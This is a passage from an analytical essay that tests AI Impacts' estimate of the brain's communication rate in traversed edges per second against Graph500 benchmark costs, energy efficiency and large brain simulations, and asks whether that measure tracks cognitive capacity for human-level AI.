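Each GPU in the record run contributed 50 GTEPS. At that speed, reaching the top of the brain's range, 640,000 GTEPS, would take roughly 12,800 GPUs. Larger systems lose some speed per GPU to communication, and if the loss were as large as Fugaku's when its operators used more nodes, the number would be about 15,000. The two largest sites in Epoch AI's count together have the equivalent of 2.1 million GPUs.

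This doesn't prove that such a site could do it, because "H100-equivalents" measure computing power, and a graph search depends more on the network between the chips. But the search would need less than one per cent of the two sites' hardware, so their owners could very probably have reached the top of the range by late 2026.

They have little reason to try. The Top500 has the same problem. Its November 2026 list has only 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, according to Tom's Hardware. ITPro reports that its organisers gave a similar explanation, that AI companies are buying up the newest chips and memory, and that five large American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. As long as that continues, the public rankings will become less informative about the world's largest machines.

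### What brain-level traffic costs

AI Impacts also estimated what it would cost to match the brain. It used a price of $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, the cost of one billion traversals per second for an hour. The two ends of the range then come to

18,000 × $0.26 ≈ $4,700 per hour

640,000 × $0.26 ≈ $170,000 per hour

The price is low for a large machine of that time. AI Impacts quotes roughly $250 million for Sequoia. Spread over three years, this is about $9,500 per hour, or $0.40 per GTEPS-hour, excluding electricity. AI Impacts puts Blue Joule, a British machine that scored 1,427 GTEPS, at around $2,100 per hour, or $1.47 per GTEPS-hour. At Sequoia's price per GTEPS-hour, matching the brain's range would have cost $7,200 to $256,000 per hour.

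The forecast assumed that the number of TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years. AI Impacts compared the cost of the hardware with that of a person who earns $100 per hour. To match this, the cost had to fall by a factor of 47 at the bottom of the range and 1,700 at the top. The waiting times in years are

4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7

4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9

AI Impacts estimated that performance in the brain's range would cost $100 per hour in seven to thirteen years. Elsewhere it says seven to fourteen, but the calculation supports the first figure. Counting from May 2015, the bottom of the range should have reached that price by early 2022, and the top should reach it by spring 2028. AI Impacts said it was fairly unsure of the growth rate.

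NVIDIA's run provides a check on the forecast. NVIDIA did not publish what the run cost, so this estimate assumes that renting one H100 costs $2 to $3 per hour. At that rate, the 8,192 GPUs would cost $16,000 to $25,000 per hour, or 4 to 6 cents per GTEPS-hour. The table compares this with the price AI Impacts used in 2015 and the price its growth rate implies for November 2025.

| | AI Impacts, May 2015 | Forecast for November 2025 | NVIDIA's run at $2–3 per GPU-hour |
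|---|---|---|---|
| One GTEPS-hour | $0.26 | $0.0006 | $0.04–0.06 |
| Bottom of the brain's range, per hour | $4,700 | $11 | $720–1,080 |
| Geometric middle, per hour | $28,000 | $66 | $4,300–6,400 |
| Top of the brain's range, per hour | $170,000 | $390 | $26,000–38,000 |

The price of a GTEPS-hour should have fallen about 420-fold in ten and a half years, but on this check it fell four- to sevenfold, a rate of tenfold every 13 to 16 years. The bottom of the range still costs at least seven times the $100 that AI Impacts expected by 2022.

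The exact rental price makes little difference to this conclusion. The bottom of the range, 18,000 GTEPS, takes 360 H100s at 50 GTEPS each, so renting them for under $100 per hour would require a price below 28 cents per GPU per hour. For the top of the range, the price would have to be below one cent.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. AI Impacts calculated the hourly cost of supercomputers by spreading the purchase price over three years, while a rental price also covers electricity, staff and the owner's profit. Demand for AI hardware may also have raised rental prices, since ITPro describes a shortage of chips and memory. The comparison ignores inflation, and correcting for it would make the real fall in price about a third larger. None of these comes close to explaining the 65- to 100-fold gap between the forecast and estimated prices.

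NVIDIA's machine may also not be the cheapest way to buy TEPS. NVIDIA claims it delivers three times the performance per dollar of another top-ten system with about 9,000 nodes, but doesn't show the calculation. If the claim is right, the other system would cost 12 to 18 cents per GTEPS-hour, not much less than the 2015 price.

Much smaller machines could be far cheaper. Tianhe-HNU, a single server at Hunan University in China, scored 1,845 GTEPS on a graph of scale 26. Ten of these servers would have a combined score above the bottom of the brain's range. Each could cost up to about $260,000 while keeping the total under $100 per hour over three years, and a 64-core server probably costs much less than that. On this reading, the early part of the forecast came true.

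But ten servers searching ten separate graphs don't communicate with each other, and measuring the brain in TEPS was meant to capture communication across one large network. Each server's graph has about a billion edges, while AI Impacts' lowest count for the brain is 180 trillion synapses. The forecast failed for machines that can search a very large graph, which are the ones AI Impacts compared with the brain.

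### Energy per traversal

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Dividing AI Impacts' range by this gives 900 to 32,000 GTEPS per watt. If all of the brain's energy goes to synaptic events, each event uses between 0.03 and 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

The Green Graph500, a companion ranking, divides a computer's score by the power it draws. It has separate lists for small and big graphs. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), the small graphs are of scale 29 or below and the big ones of scale 30 or above. The leaders reach 22.3 GTEPS per watt on small graphs and 6.3 on big ones.

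The largest supercomputers are not on these lists, but their efficiency can be estimated. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives Fugaku's power as 28.33 megawatts. For NVIDIA's run, the table uses an assumed 700 watts per GPU, the maximum rating of this type of H100, and omits the power used by the rest of the system.

| System | Nodes | Scale | GTEPS per watt | Picojoules per traversal |
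|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | – | – | 900–32,000 | 0.03–1.1 |
| Tianhe-HNU, first on small graphs | 1 | 26 | 22.3 | 45 |
| Tianhe Exa-node Prototype, first on big graphs | 1 | 30 | 6.3 | 160 |
| NVIDIA's H100 system, GPUs only | about 1,000 | 41 | 0.07 | 14,000 |
| TSUBAME4.0 | 128 | 31 | 0.014 | 74,000 |
| Fugaku | 152,064 | 43 | 0.007 | 139,000 |

The brain is 40 to 1,400 times as energy-efficient as the small-graph leader, 140 to 5,100 times as efficient as the big-graph leader, and 125,000 to 4.4 million times as efficient as Fugaku. Using Tang's density, the brain achieves 2,500 to 4,600 GTEPS per watt. This narrows the range to 110 to 200 times the efficiency of the small-graph leader, and the brain remains several hundred thousand times as efficient as Fugaku.

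Fugaku is the fairer comparison because its graph has nearly as many edges as the brain has synapses. A graph of scale 30, which the ranking counts as big, has only 17 billion edges, about a ten-thousandth of AI Impacts' lowest synapse count, and fits in the memory of one server.

Efficiency drops steeply when a search runs on many nodes. TSUBAME4.0, a Japanese supercomputer, searched a graph only twice as large as the big-graph leader's, but used 128 nodes and about 465 times as much energy per traversal. Graph size alone doesn't explain why the large machines are so inefficient, since Polymer2, a server with entries on both lists, was almost as efficient at scale 30 (0.69 GTEPS per watt) as at scale 29 (0.70).

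Some of the reported power figures are doubtful. Tianhe-HNU is listed at 83 watts for a server with 64 cores and about 3 terabytes of memory, while Polymer2, with 56 cores and a sixth as much memory, is listed at 510 watts. Tianhe-HNU's figure may leave out part of the server. If so, the best efficiency on small graphs is lower than 22.3. TSUBAME4.0 has the same score on two Graph500 lists, but its listed power is 885 kilowatts on one and 394 on the other. Fugaku's 28.33 megawatts is a general figure for the machine, which may draw less during a graph search because its arithmetic units are used little.

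The brain uses its 20 watts for much more than spikes. Lennie estimates that spikes account for only about a ninth of the neocortex's energy use. If only that energy counted, each synaptic event would use about a ninth as much, and the gap would be even wider. Using the total is more consistent, though, because a computer's power figure also includes what it uses just to stay switched on.

The top six machines for small graphs, and their scores, were the same in Graph500's *November 2024 Green* (2024) as a year later. One of them, JiFeng, is a prototype built on a chip that its designers can reconfigure for graph search. It reaches 12.5 GTEPS per watt on a graph with only a million vertices, while Tianhe-HNU uses ordinary Intel processors. This weakly supports AI Impacts' guess that custom hardware would help less with communication than with computation.

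Electricity alone can cost more than $100 per hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $100 buys one megawatt for an hour. A machine as efficient as Fugaku would need 2.5 megawatts to reach the bottom of the brain's range, which would cost $250 per hour. NVIDIA's GPUs would need 0.25 megawatts for the same speed, or $25 per hour. At the top of the range, they would need about nine megawatts, or around $900 per hour.

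## Whether benchmark scores predict the speed of brain simulations

If AI Impacts is right to treat the brain's TEPS figure as a lower bound, a computer that simulates a brain in real time must traverse at least that many edges per second. Researchers have run large brain simulations on machines with Graph500 scores, so the speed of the simulations can be compared with those scores.

The number of synaptic events that a computer delivers per second is

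S × r / D

where S is the number of synapses in the model, r is the mean firing rate, and D is the slowdown, the seconds of computer time needed for one second of simulated activity. If the lower bound is right, this number should never exceed the machine's score. If the score also predicts simulation speed, the two should stay in roughly the same proportion from one run to the next.

### Forty minutes for one second

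The clearest test is a simulation run on the K computer. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes a simulated network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about one per cent of the brain's network. Simulating one second took 40 minutes on all 82,944 of the machine's processors. The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the machine and the simulation program, NEST, rather than to learn about the brain.

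The announcement gives no firing rate, but Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, supply one. Their final version of the run had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and took 2,482 seconds per simulated second. It used settings that give each neuron 6,000 synapses and about 4.5 spikes per second. The announced network also had about 6,000 synapses per neuron, so it probably fired at the same rate. For the final version, the calculation is

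11.1 × 10^12 × 4.5 / 2,482 ≈ 2.0 × 10^10 events per second

The figures in the announcement give almost the same result. The K computer's Graph500 score in June 2013 was 5.5 × 10^12 TEPS, about 270 times the simulation's rate. By the June 2019 list, a better search program had raised the score on the same hardware to 3.13 × 10^13 TEPS. This widened the gap to about 1,600 times without the simulation becoming any slower.

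### Where the time went

Arithmetic accounts for almost none of the gap. NEST updates each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, and Kunkel and colleagues estimate that each update takes about ten floating-point operations. The updates therefore take 1.9 × 10^14 operations per simulated second, which the K computer could do in about 0.02 seconds at its peak speed.

Fixed delays don't explain it either. The nodes exchanged spikes every 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time, or 667 times per simulated second, and the computer spent 3.7 seconds on each interval. A few milliseconds of waiting at each exchange would account for very little of that time.

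Most of the work was finding the synapses. Kunkel and colleagues say that most operations were random memory accesses caused by delivering spikes. NEST sent every spike to every node, where eight threads each kept a separate record of the synapses they handled. The machine had 663,552 threads, and a neuron with 6,000 synapses has targets on fewer than 1% of them. On the other threads, looking up the neuron would turn up no synapses.

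The cost of these lookups can be estimated. The network produced 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second. If every thread looked up every spike, as the design implies, the machine made

8.4 × 10^9 × 663,552 / 2,482 ≈ 2.2 × 10^12 lookups per second

On this estimate, the K computer searched its memory at about 40 per cent of the rate given by its Graph500 score that year, but more than 99 per cent of the lookups delivered no event. Delivering an event also took more work than traversing a benchmark edge, because most of the synapses changed in strength with use, so the program had to write to memory as well as read from it.

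### Later runs

Later simulations on the K computer did much better. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, describe three of them, including their own model of the cerebellum. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, report a model with as many neurons as a human brain, which ran on 14,012 GPUs in China. They also survey earlier work, including Compass, an IBM program that ran on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer.

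| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Spikes per second | Slowdown | Events per second | TEPS score | Score ÷ events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, K computer | 1.9 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 4.5 | 2,482 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 5.5 × 10^12 | 270 |
| Random network, K computer, newer NEST | 1.5 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 7.6 | 800 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 200 |
| Cortex, K computer | 6.0 × 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 4 | 322 | 3.0 × 10^11 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 100 |
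| Cerebellum, K computer | 6.9 × 10^10 | 5.4 × 10^12 | 2 | 578 | 1.9 × 10^10 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 1,600 |
| Compass, Blue Gene/Q | 6.5 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 8.1 | 388 | 3.3 × 10^11 | – | – |
| Whole brain, 14,012 GPUs | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 7 | 65 | 5.1 × 10^12 | – | – |
| The same, faster firing | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 30 | 119 | 1.2 × 10^13 | – | – |

Two of the firing rates are inferred. The second network's rate is inferred from Kunkel's other group of settings, which has about as many synapses per neuron and in which neurons fire 7.6 times per second. The cerebellum's rate is an average over its cell types at rest, and about 99 per cent of its neurons are granule cells, which fired 1.9 times per second. This average may be too low for the 578-second run, which Yamaura and colleagues call a simulation of resting activity in one place but seem to describe as strongly stimulated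 in another. Even if the true rate was ten times as high, the cerebellum's gap would still be about 160.

The four runs on the K computer ranged from 1.9 × 10^10 to 3.0 × 10^11 events per second, a 16-fold difference on one machine. A single score for the machine can't predict that difference. The fastest run, the cortex model, used only 77 per cent of the nodes.

Better software accounts for part of the range. The newer version of NEST delivered eight times as many events per second as the 2013 run on a similar random network. The cortex model used a different program, MONET, which divides a sheet of brain tissue into tiles and assigns them to the processors. Each tile exchanges spikes only with the tiles around it, so the program avoids sending every spike to every tile. This works only if most connections are short, which they are not in the random networks.

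### Time that does not depend on spikes

The cerebellum model also ran on MONET but delivered the fewest events per second of the four models. It had 69 billion neurons but only about 79 synapses per neuron, so the computer had many neurons to update for each event it delivered. Yamaura and colleagues divide the 578 seconds into 150 for updating neurons, 225 for calculating their synaptic inputs and 202 for communication between nodes. Even with instant communication, the run would have taken 375 seconds.

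With the same load on each node, communication took 48 seconds on 40,000 nodes and more than four times as long on the full machine. The team suspects that the job system placed neighbouring tiles on distant nodes, and that small differences in activity left more nodes waiting for the slowest one.

The cerebellum model's running time barely depended on how many events it had to deliver. In a smaller version on 1,024 nodes, one simulated second took 416 seconds under strong input and 403 at rest. Communication fell from 11 per cent of the time to less than one per cent, but the computer still had to update every neuron and its inputs 10,000 times per simulated second. (Lu and colleagues list the full cerebellum run at 416 seconds, which seems to be this smaller version's time.)

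The whole-brain model shows the same effect. One simulated second took 65 seconds with an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds with 15, and 118.8 with 30. Quadrupling the number of events less than doubled the time. Between 7 and 15 spikes per second, each extra spike per neuron added about 1.7 seconds. If that trend continued at lower rates, a simulated second would take about 53 seconds even if no neuron fired.

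Real neurons probably fire far less often than those in the model. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, the same line gives a slowdown of about 53 and 1.4 × 10^11 events per second, less than a thirtieth of the rate at 7 spikes per second. This drop in firing rate would reduce the brain's TEPS figure 44-fold but shorten the simulation time by only about a fifth.

Lu and colleagues conclude that memory access and communication limited their simulation more than arithmetic did. Each GPU could in theory do about 9 trillion floating-point operations per second. When adding up spikes from neurons on the same GPU, it did 2 to 5 billion, because the spikes were sparse and the data they needed lay scattered in memory. All the GPUs also had to finish each one-millisecond step before the next could begin, so every step took as long as the slowest GPU needed. The team used a program to place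 strongly connected neurons on the same GPU and balance the traffic between GPUs.

These findings partly support AI Impacts' case for measuring communication, since peak FLOPS would predict these running times very poorly. But TEPS leaves out the computation needed to update neurons that receive no spikes, which could be most of the total when few neurons are firing.

### The same model on two machines

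Researchers have run the same model of the macaque visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on different computers. According to *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, each simulated second took about 12 minutes on 1,024 nodes of JUQUEEN, a Blue Gene/Q machine at Jülich in Germany. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran the model about 48 times as fast, taking about 15 seconds per simulated second on 32 NVIDIA V100 GPUs with a version of NEST written for GPUs.

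Graph500 lists several Blue Gene/Q machines with 1,024 nodes at 382 GTEPS, a computer with one V100 at 319 GTEPS, and another with four V100s at 392 GTEPS. If 32 V100s lost no speed to communication, they would score about 10,200 GTEPS, or 27 times as much as the Blue Gene/Q machines. If they scaled as badly as the four-GPU computer, they would score only eight times as much. The scores would have correctly predicted which machine was faster but underestimated its advantage by a factor of two to six. Some of that advantage comes from newer simulation software, which Graph500 doesn't measure.

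Predictions for Fugaku also depend on the measure. Yamaura and colleagues expected it to have 100 times the K computer's computing capability and to run the cerebellum model in real time. Dividing the K computer's 578 seconds by 100 gives about 6 seconds, which is close to real time but still slower. Fugaku's latest Graph500 score is only 6.5 times the K computer's, which gives 89 seconds. Neither estimate accounts for improvements to the program.

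### The newest runs

The most detailed recent simulation on Fugaku is of the mouse cortex. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses. Biophysical neurons represent a cell's electrical behaviour in much more detail than the point neurons in the table.

The model's event rate must have been far below Fugaku's score. If the model had run in real time with every neuron firing ten times per second, it would have delivered 2.6 × 10^11 events per second, about 1/780 of the score. This is weak evidence about the machine's communication, though, because detailed neurons need much more calculation than point neurons. Golosio and colleagues write that programs for detailed neurons have to solve a great many equations, while simulations of large networks of point neurons mainly have to move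 spikes between nodes.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the full Fugaku system. Being able to fit a model on a machine doesn't show how fast the model would run.

Researchers aim to simulate the human cortex on JUPITER, a newer supercomputer at Jülich. Golosio and colleagues, who include Markus Diesmann, project that it could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and the largest had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. Futurism reported the projection in 2026 as something the team, led by Diesmann, had already demonstrated.

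To estimate what larger machines could hold, the team had four GPUs build their share alone of a much bigger network. This test measures memory use and construction time, but not how fast the full simulation would run, because no spikes travel between neurons.

The test network's neurons fired about 8 times per second. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would produce 8 × 10^14 synaptic events per simulated second, about twice the number of edges that NVIDIA's record Graph500 run traversed in a second. In the 2013 announcement, Diesmann predicted that exascale computers, which can do at least 10^18 operations per second, would make it possible to simulate the whole brain at the level of single neurons and synapses, but he did not say that the simulation would run in real time.

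### How much of the lower bound survives

No run in the table with a known score delivered events faster than its machine traversed edges in the benchmark. The runs are therefore consistent with the lower-bound reading, but the bound is very loose. On the K computer, the score was 100 to 1,600 times the event rate.

At the synapse density that Tang and colleagues measured, a human brain produces roughly 5 to 9 × 10^13 events per second. If the K computer's gaps applied, a machine that matched the brain's TEPS figure would run the simulation 100 to 1,600 times slower than real time. A real-time simulation would then need between 5 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^17 TEPS, or 12 to 350 times NVIDIA's record. Better software could narrow the gap, but the brain's low firing rate would probably widen it.

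A machine's Graph500 score is also not a strict limit on how fast it can simulate a brain. The benchmark measures how fast a machine searches a shuffled graph, which is an unusually hard case. If each node stored the synapses it holds from any one neuron in a single block of memory, it could read them in sequence after receiving one message. Such a program could in principle deliver more events per second than the machine's benchmark score, especially on a few large nodes. The simulation would still have to reach at least the brain's event rate, but the TEPS score would not be the right measure of whether a machine could do so.

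A program can also avoid handling synapses one by one. Golosio and colleagues say that the Digital Brain, the platform behind the whole-brain run, does not store information about individual synapses. Lu and colleagues describe tables with a source, type and weight for each connection, but their GPUs had only 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes per synapse. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes nearly all of that, so the program probably compresses or shares some of the data. A simulation that replaced groups of synapses with averages could fall below the bound, but it would no longer be the kind of simulation AI Impacts had in mind.

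The whole-brain run is simplified in other ways too. It has about 560 synapses per neuron, roughly a quarter of AI Impacts' lowest estimate. Its neurons also fire too often, which more than offsets the missing synapses in the event count. Even the slowest version produces 3.3 × 10^14 events per simulated second, four to seven times the estimate for a real brain based on Tang's density.

### Machines rated in synaptic operations

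Neuromorphic computers use circuits that imitate networks of neurons, and their makers often state speed in synaptic operations per second. This measure is closer to the brain's figure than TEPS is, because one operation is the processing of one spike at one synapse, which is what AI Impacts' formula counts.

In December 2023, Western Sydney University announced its DeepSouth computer with a capacity of 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, and compared this to the human brain. The figure is within AI Impacts' range, about twice the range's geometric midpoint, and three to five times the estimate based on Tang's density. But the university gave it before the machine was running, so it was a design capacity, not a measured speed.

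Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, has a peak rating of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. The machine supports up to 128 billion synapses, so each would have to process about 3,000 spikes per second to reach that peak. Hala Point could therefore match a brain's event rate on paper with less than a thousandth of its synapses, because a brain uses each synapse only rarely.

The whole-brain run on GPUs delivered at most 12 trillion events per second, about a nineteenth of DeepSouth's rating. The GPU figure comes from a complete simulation, including the time spent updating neurons and waiting for messages, so DeepSouth isn't necessarily 19 times as fast. A fair comparison would need a run of a specified network on a neuromorphic machine, with its firing rate and slowdown reported.

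## What the comparison says about cognitive capacity and AI

A program that reasons as well as a person might work completely differently from a brain simulation. To apply the brain's TEPS figure to such a program, one must also argue that communication limits any system with the brain's abilities.

### The argument for parity

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Communication between neurons limits what a brain can do.
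2. Communication would also limit a machine that did the same work.
3. A machine with the brain's TEPS therefore has roughly enough hardware for human-level performance, given the right software.

AI Impacts had several reasons to think that communication limits the brain. The brain is a large computer, and as a computer grows, the number of connections its processors need to communicate quickly grows faster than the number of processors. Artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by adjustable weights, seemed to have the same problem. In 2015 programmers usually kept each network on one machine because sending data between processors took so many resources. The brain also devotes much of its energy and mass to communication, and evolution would probably have used those resources elsewhere if communication were not valuable.

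AI Impacts cautioned that a bottleneck in the brain does not strongly imply one in a comparable computer, because "a different kind of architecture might be bottlenecked by different factors". In her shorter post, Grace wrote that if human-level TEPS is enough for human-level AI, AI should replace well-paid people once the price falls far enough.

### What the brain spends on communication

AI Impacts used Lennie's energy budget for the neocortex to estimate that at least 10 per cent of the brain's energy goes to communication. In that budget, spikes use 13 per cent of the energy, and sending them along axons takes a third of that, or about 4 per cent of the total. The other 6 percentage points have to come from the 28 per cent that neurons use to stay charged at rest. AI Impacts suspected that axons accounted for some of that 28 per cent but did not calculate how much.

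According to Lennie's anatomical figures, an average cortical neuron has 100 millimetres of axon, 0.3 micrometres thick, and 10 millimetres of dendrite (the branches that receive signals), 0.9 micrometres thick. The axon has about three-quarters of the neuron's membrane. If all membrane leaks charge at the same rate, a rough calculation suggests that axons use about 21 per cent of the cortex's energy just to stay charged. The energy used to send spikes raises their share to about a quarter, so an estimate of 10 per cent looks cautious.

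Levy and Calvert (2021) report a far more lopsided ratio in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. A preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives the underlying amounts as 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. Levy and Calvert (2020) had put the ratio at just over 20 in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*.

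Any such ratio depends on what counts as computation. In Lennie's energy budget, 52 per cent of the energy used for a spike goes to the electrical response it causes in the receiving neurons. If that response is computation and only the spike's passage along the axon is communication, computation uses 1.6 times as much energy as communication. If maintaining the axons' resting charge also counts as communication, communication uses nearly four times as much energy as computation. The evidence supports the view that communication uses a lot of energy, but the ratio of 35 is too unreliable to base conclusions on.

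### Why a high cost doesn't show a bottleneck

Communication is a bottleneck if more of it would make the brain perform better. Energy use alone can't show whether this is the case, because two quite different brains could use the same amount of energy.

Suppose that each unit of performance requires one unit of computation, costing 0.1 watts, and one unit of communication, costing 3.5 watts. Communication then takes 35 times as much energy, but adding more of it would achieve nothing without more computation to go with it. Now suppose instead that performance is proportional to

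x^a × y^b

where x is the energy spent on computation and y the energy spent on communication. The best way to divide a fixed supply is in the ratio a to b. If the brain has found the best division and it is 1 to 35, a one per cent increase in communication improves performance 35 times as much as a one per cent increase in computation. The energy bill is the same in both cases, but communication is the main limit only in the second.

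The evolutionary argument has the same weakness. In a well-adapted brain, moving a little energy from one use to the other would bring no gain, no matter how unequally the energy was divided between them.

Anatomy provides somewhat better evidence. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* argues that brains probably have to sacrifice some computing power to limit their size and biochemical costs. According to *Making BREAD*, white matter, which is the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of the human brain, although it uses less energy than grey matter. Wiring is therefore probably one of the limits on the brain. But TEPS is a poor measure of that limit, because it counts a spike that crosses the whole brain the same as one that reaches a neighbouring neuron.

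### Traffic without thought

If TEPS measured cognitive capacity, it should differ between brains, and between states of one brain, with very different abilities. But mental effort barely changes it. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports that a review of brain-scan studies by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than one at rest. Even if all the extra energy went to spikes, which account for 13 per cent of the energy in Lennie's budget, the firing rate would rise by only about 40 per cent. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in AI Impacts' estimate, whose upper bound is 36 times its lower bound.

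Deep sleep is a sharper test because the sleeper is largely unaware of the world and can't reason about it. Lennie notes that the brain uses less energy in sleep, but cortical neurons keep firing. Recordings in animals show that they alternate between bursts and short pauses, and that their average firing rates are not far below those of waking. Even if the rate halved, the estimate based on Tang's synapse density would fall only to 2.5 to 4.5 × 10^13 TEPS, still above the bottom of AI Impacts' range.

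In a generalised seizure, vast numbers of neurons fire together at abnormally high rates, so traffic in the brain rises, yet the person loses consciousness. Under Lennie's energy budget, if cortical neurons fired at ten times their normal average, or 1.6 spikes per second, the cortex would need a little over twice its usual energy. With AI Impacts' lowest synapse count, a whole brain firing at that rate would perform 2.9 × 10^14 TEPS, which is more than it performs when the person is awake and thinking.

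It also matters where in the brain the signals travel. The cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and its best-understood function is coordinating movement. The few people known to have been born without one typically have trouble with balance and speech, and often some difficulty in thinking, but they are much less impaired than the loss of four-fifths of a brain's neurons would suggest. In the model that Yamaura and colleagues ran on the K computer, cerebellar neurons had about 79 synapses each and fired about twice per second. That gives 1.1 × 10^13 TEPS for the cerebellum alone, 60 per cent of AI Impacts' lowest figure for a whole brain.

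An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, and nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. For both species, the table uses human figures of 79 synapses and two spikes per second for a cerebellar neuron, and 6,940 synapses and 0.24 spikes per second for a cortical one, which fit Tang's density. It leaves out the rest of the brain. For the human cortex, it uses 16 billion neurons instead of AI Impacts' 20 billion, to be consistent with 69 billion in the cerebellum.

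| | Cortical neurons | TEPS in the cortex | Cerebellar neurons | TEPS in the cerebellum | Total TEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion | 2.7 × 10^13 | 69 billion | 1.1 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^13 |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 0.9 × 10^13 | 251 billion | 4.0 × 10^13 | 4.9 × 10^13 |

Elephant neurons may well have different synapse counts and firing rates, so the elephant's higher total is not reliable. But the table shows how two brains could have broadly similar scores with most of their signaling in different parts of the brain. Elephants are intelligent, though few people would say they match humans in the abilities that matter for human-level AI, such as language and mathematics.

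### Necessary or sufficient

A defender of the measure can reply that TEPS was meant only as a necessary condition for human-level thought. Seizures, sleep and elephants show that a high score isn't sufficient, but they don't show that a machine could think at a human level with a low one.

The reply weakens the conclusion a good deal. If matching the brain's TEPS is necessary but not sufficient, a computer that reaches the brain's range has met only one requirement. Sequoia met it in 2014, but we can't tell from that how many others remained.

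The claim that a computer needs the brain's TEPS also lacks support, except for computers that simulate the brain. AI Impacts gave no minimum TEPS for a computer that produces the same behaviour by other means. The existence of people born without a cerebellum suggests that much of human thought needs less than the brain's full TEPS.

Mental arithmetic is a more extreme example. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers (up to ten digits each) in your head uses a lot of spikes but requires only one floating-point operation. On the estimate based on Tang's density, the whole brain handles about 2 × 10^16 synaptic events if the multiplication takes five minutes. Carlsmith adds that evolution did not shape the brain for such calculations and that recognising predators or food is a fairer test. The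 brain's synaptic activity may be much closer to what those tasks require, but nobody has shown how close.

### What the count leaves out

Shuffling a brain's synapses at random, while keeping their number and firing rates the same, would leave its TEPS unchanged but destroy everything it had learned. How the synapses are organised also affects how far a signal has to travel. *Making BREAD* describes the brain as a small-world network, in which distant neurons are very unlikely to be directly connected but are only a few steps apart.

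TEPS also treats a neuron as a point where signals arrive and leave, although its dendrites may do a lot of computing in between. Carlsmith discusses an artificial network that researchers trained to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed model neuron. Scaling that network up to a whole brain gives about 10^21 FLOPS. With AI Impacts' lowest synapse count and Lennie's firing rate, that is roughly 30 million arithmetic operations per synaptic event. Carlsmith gives this result little weight because a much smaller network might be enough, but the range of possible estimates is very wide.

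Some chemical signals bypass ordinary synapses, spreading through the fluid between cells and altering how whole groups of neurons respond. Carlsmith's review presents strong evidence that these chemicals matter for performing tasks, but they act slowly and imprecisely, so they probably add little traffic. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, and including them would probably less than double his estimate of the brain's computation.

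Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells, could add more. Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, suggested updating them at every step of a simulation rather than only when a spike arrives. With one-millisecond steps, each would need 1,000 updates per second. At Lennie's firing rate, one electrical synapse for every 6,000 chemical ones would double the count. Carlsmith still expects them to matter little, mainly because experts treat their role in processing information as minor.

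Learning, which changes the strength of synapses, is a larger omission. Carlsmith singles it out as a reason a brain-like model might need 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPS instead of the 10^13 to 10^15 of his simplest estimates.

### How much weight Carlsmith gives to communication

Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used four methods to estimate the FLOPS needed to match a brain, one of them based on communication. He discussed that method only briefly, describing two ways to estimate FLOPS from communication.

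One way to estimate the brain's performance in FLOPS is to use the ratio of FLOPS to TEPS in supercomputers. AI Impacts compared eight leading supercomputers and found that they performed 500 to 600 FLOPS for every TEPS. If the same ratio holds in the brain, its TEPS range corresponds to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS.

The other compares the brain with a V100, an older NVIDIA GPU. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the TEPS proposal in 2015, estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across longer distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. Since the GPU moves more data in both cases and performs 10^14 FLOPS, the brain's computing power might be no more than that. This assumes that how well a system moves data is a guide to how well it computes.

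The results differ by a factor of 100 to 3,000, although both methods start from spikes. Much of the gap probably arises because Christiano allowed about 10 bits for each spike a neuron sends, while TEPS counts the spike once at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches.

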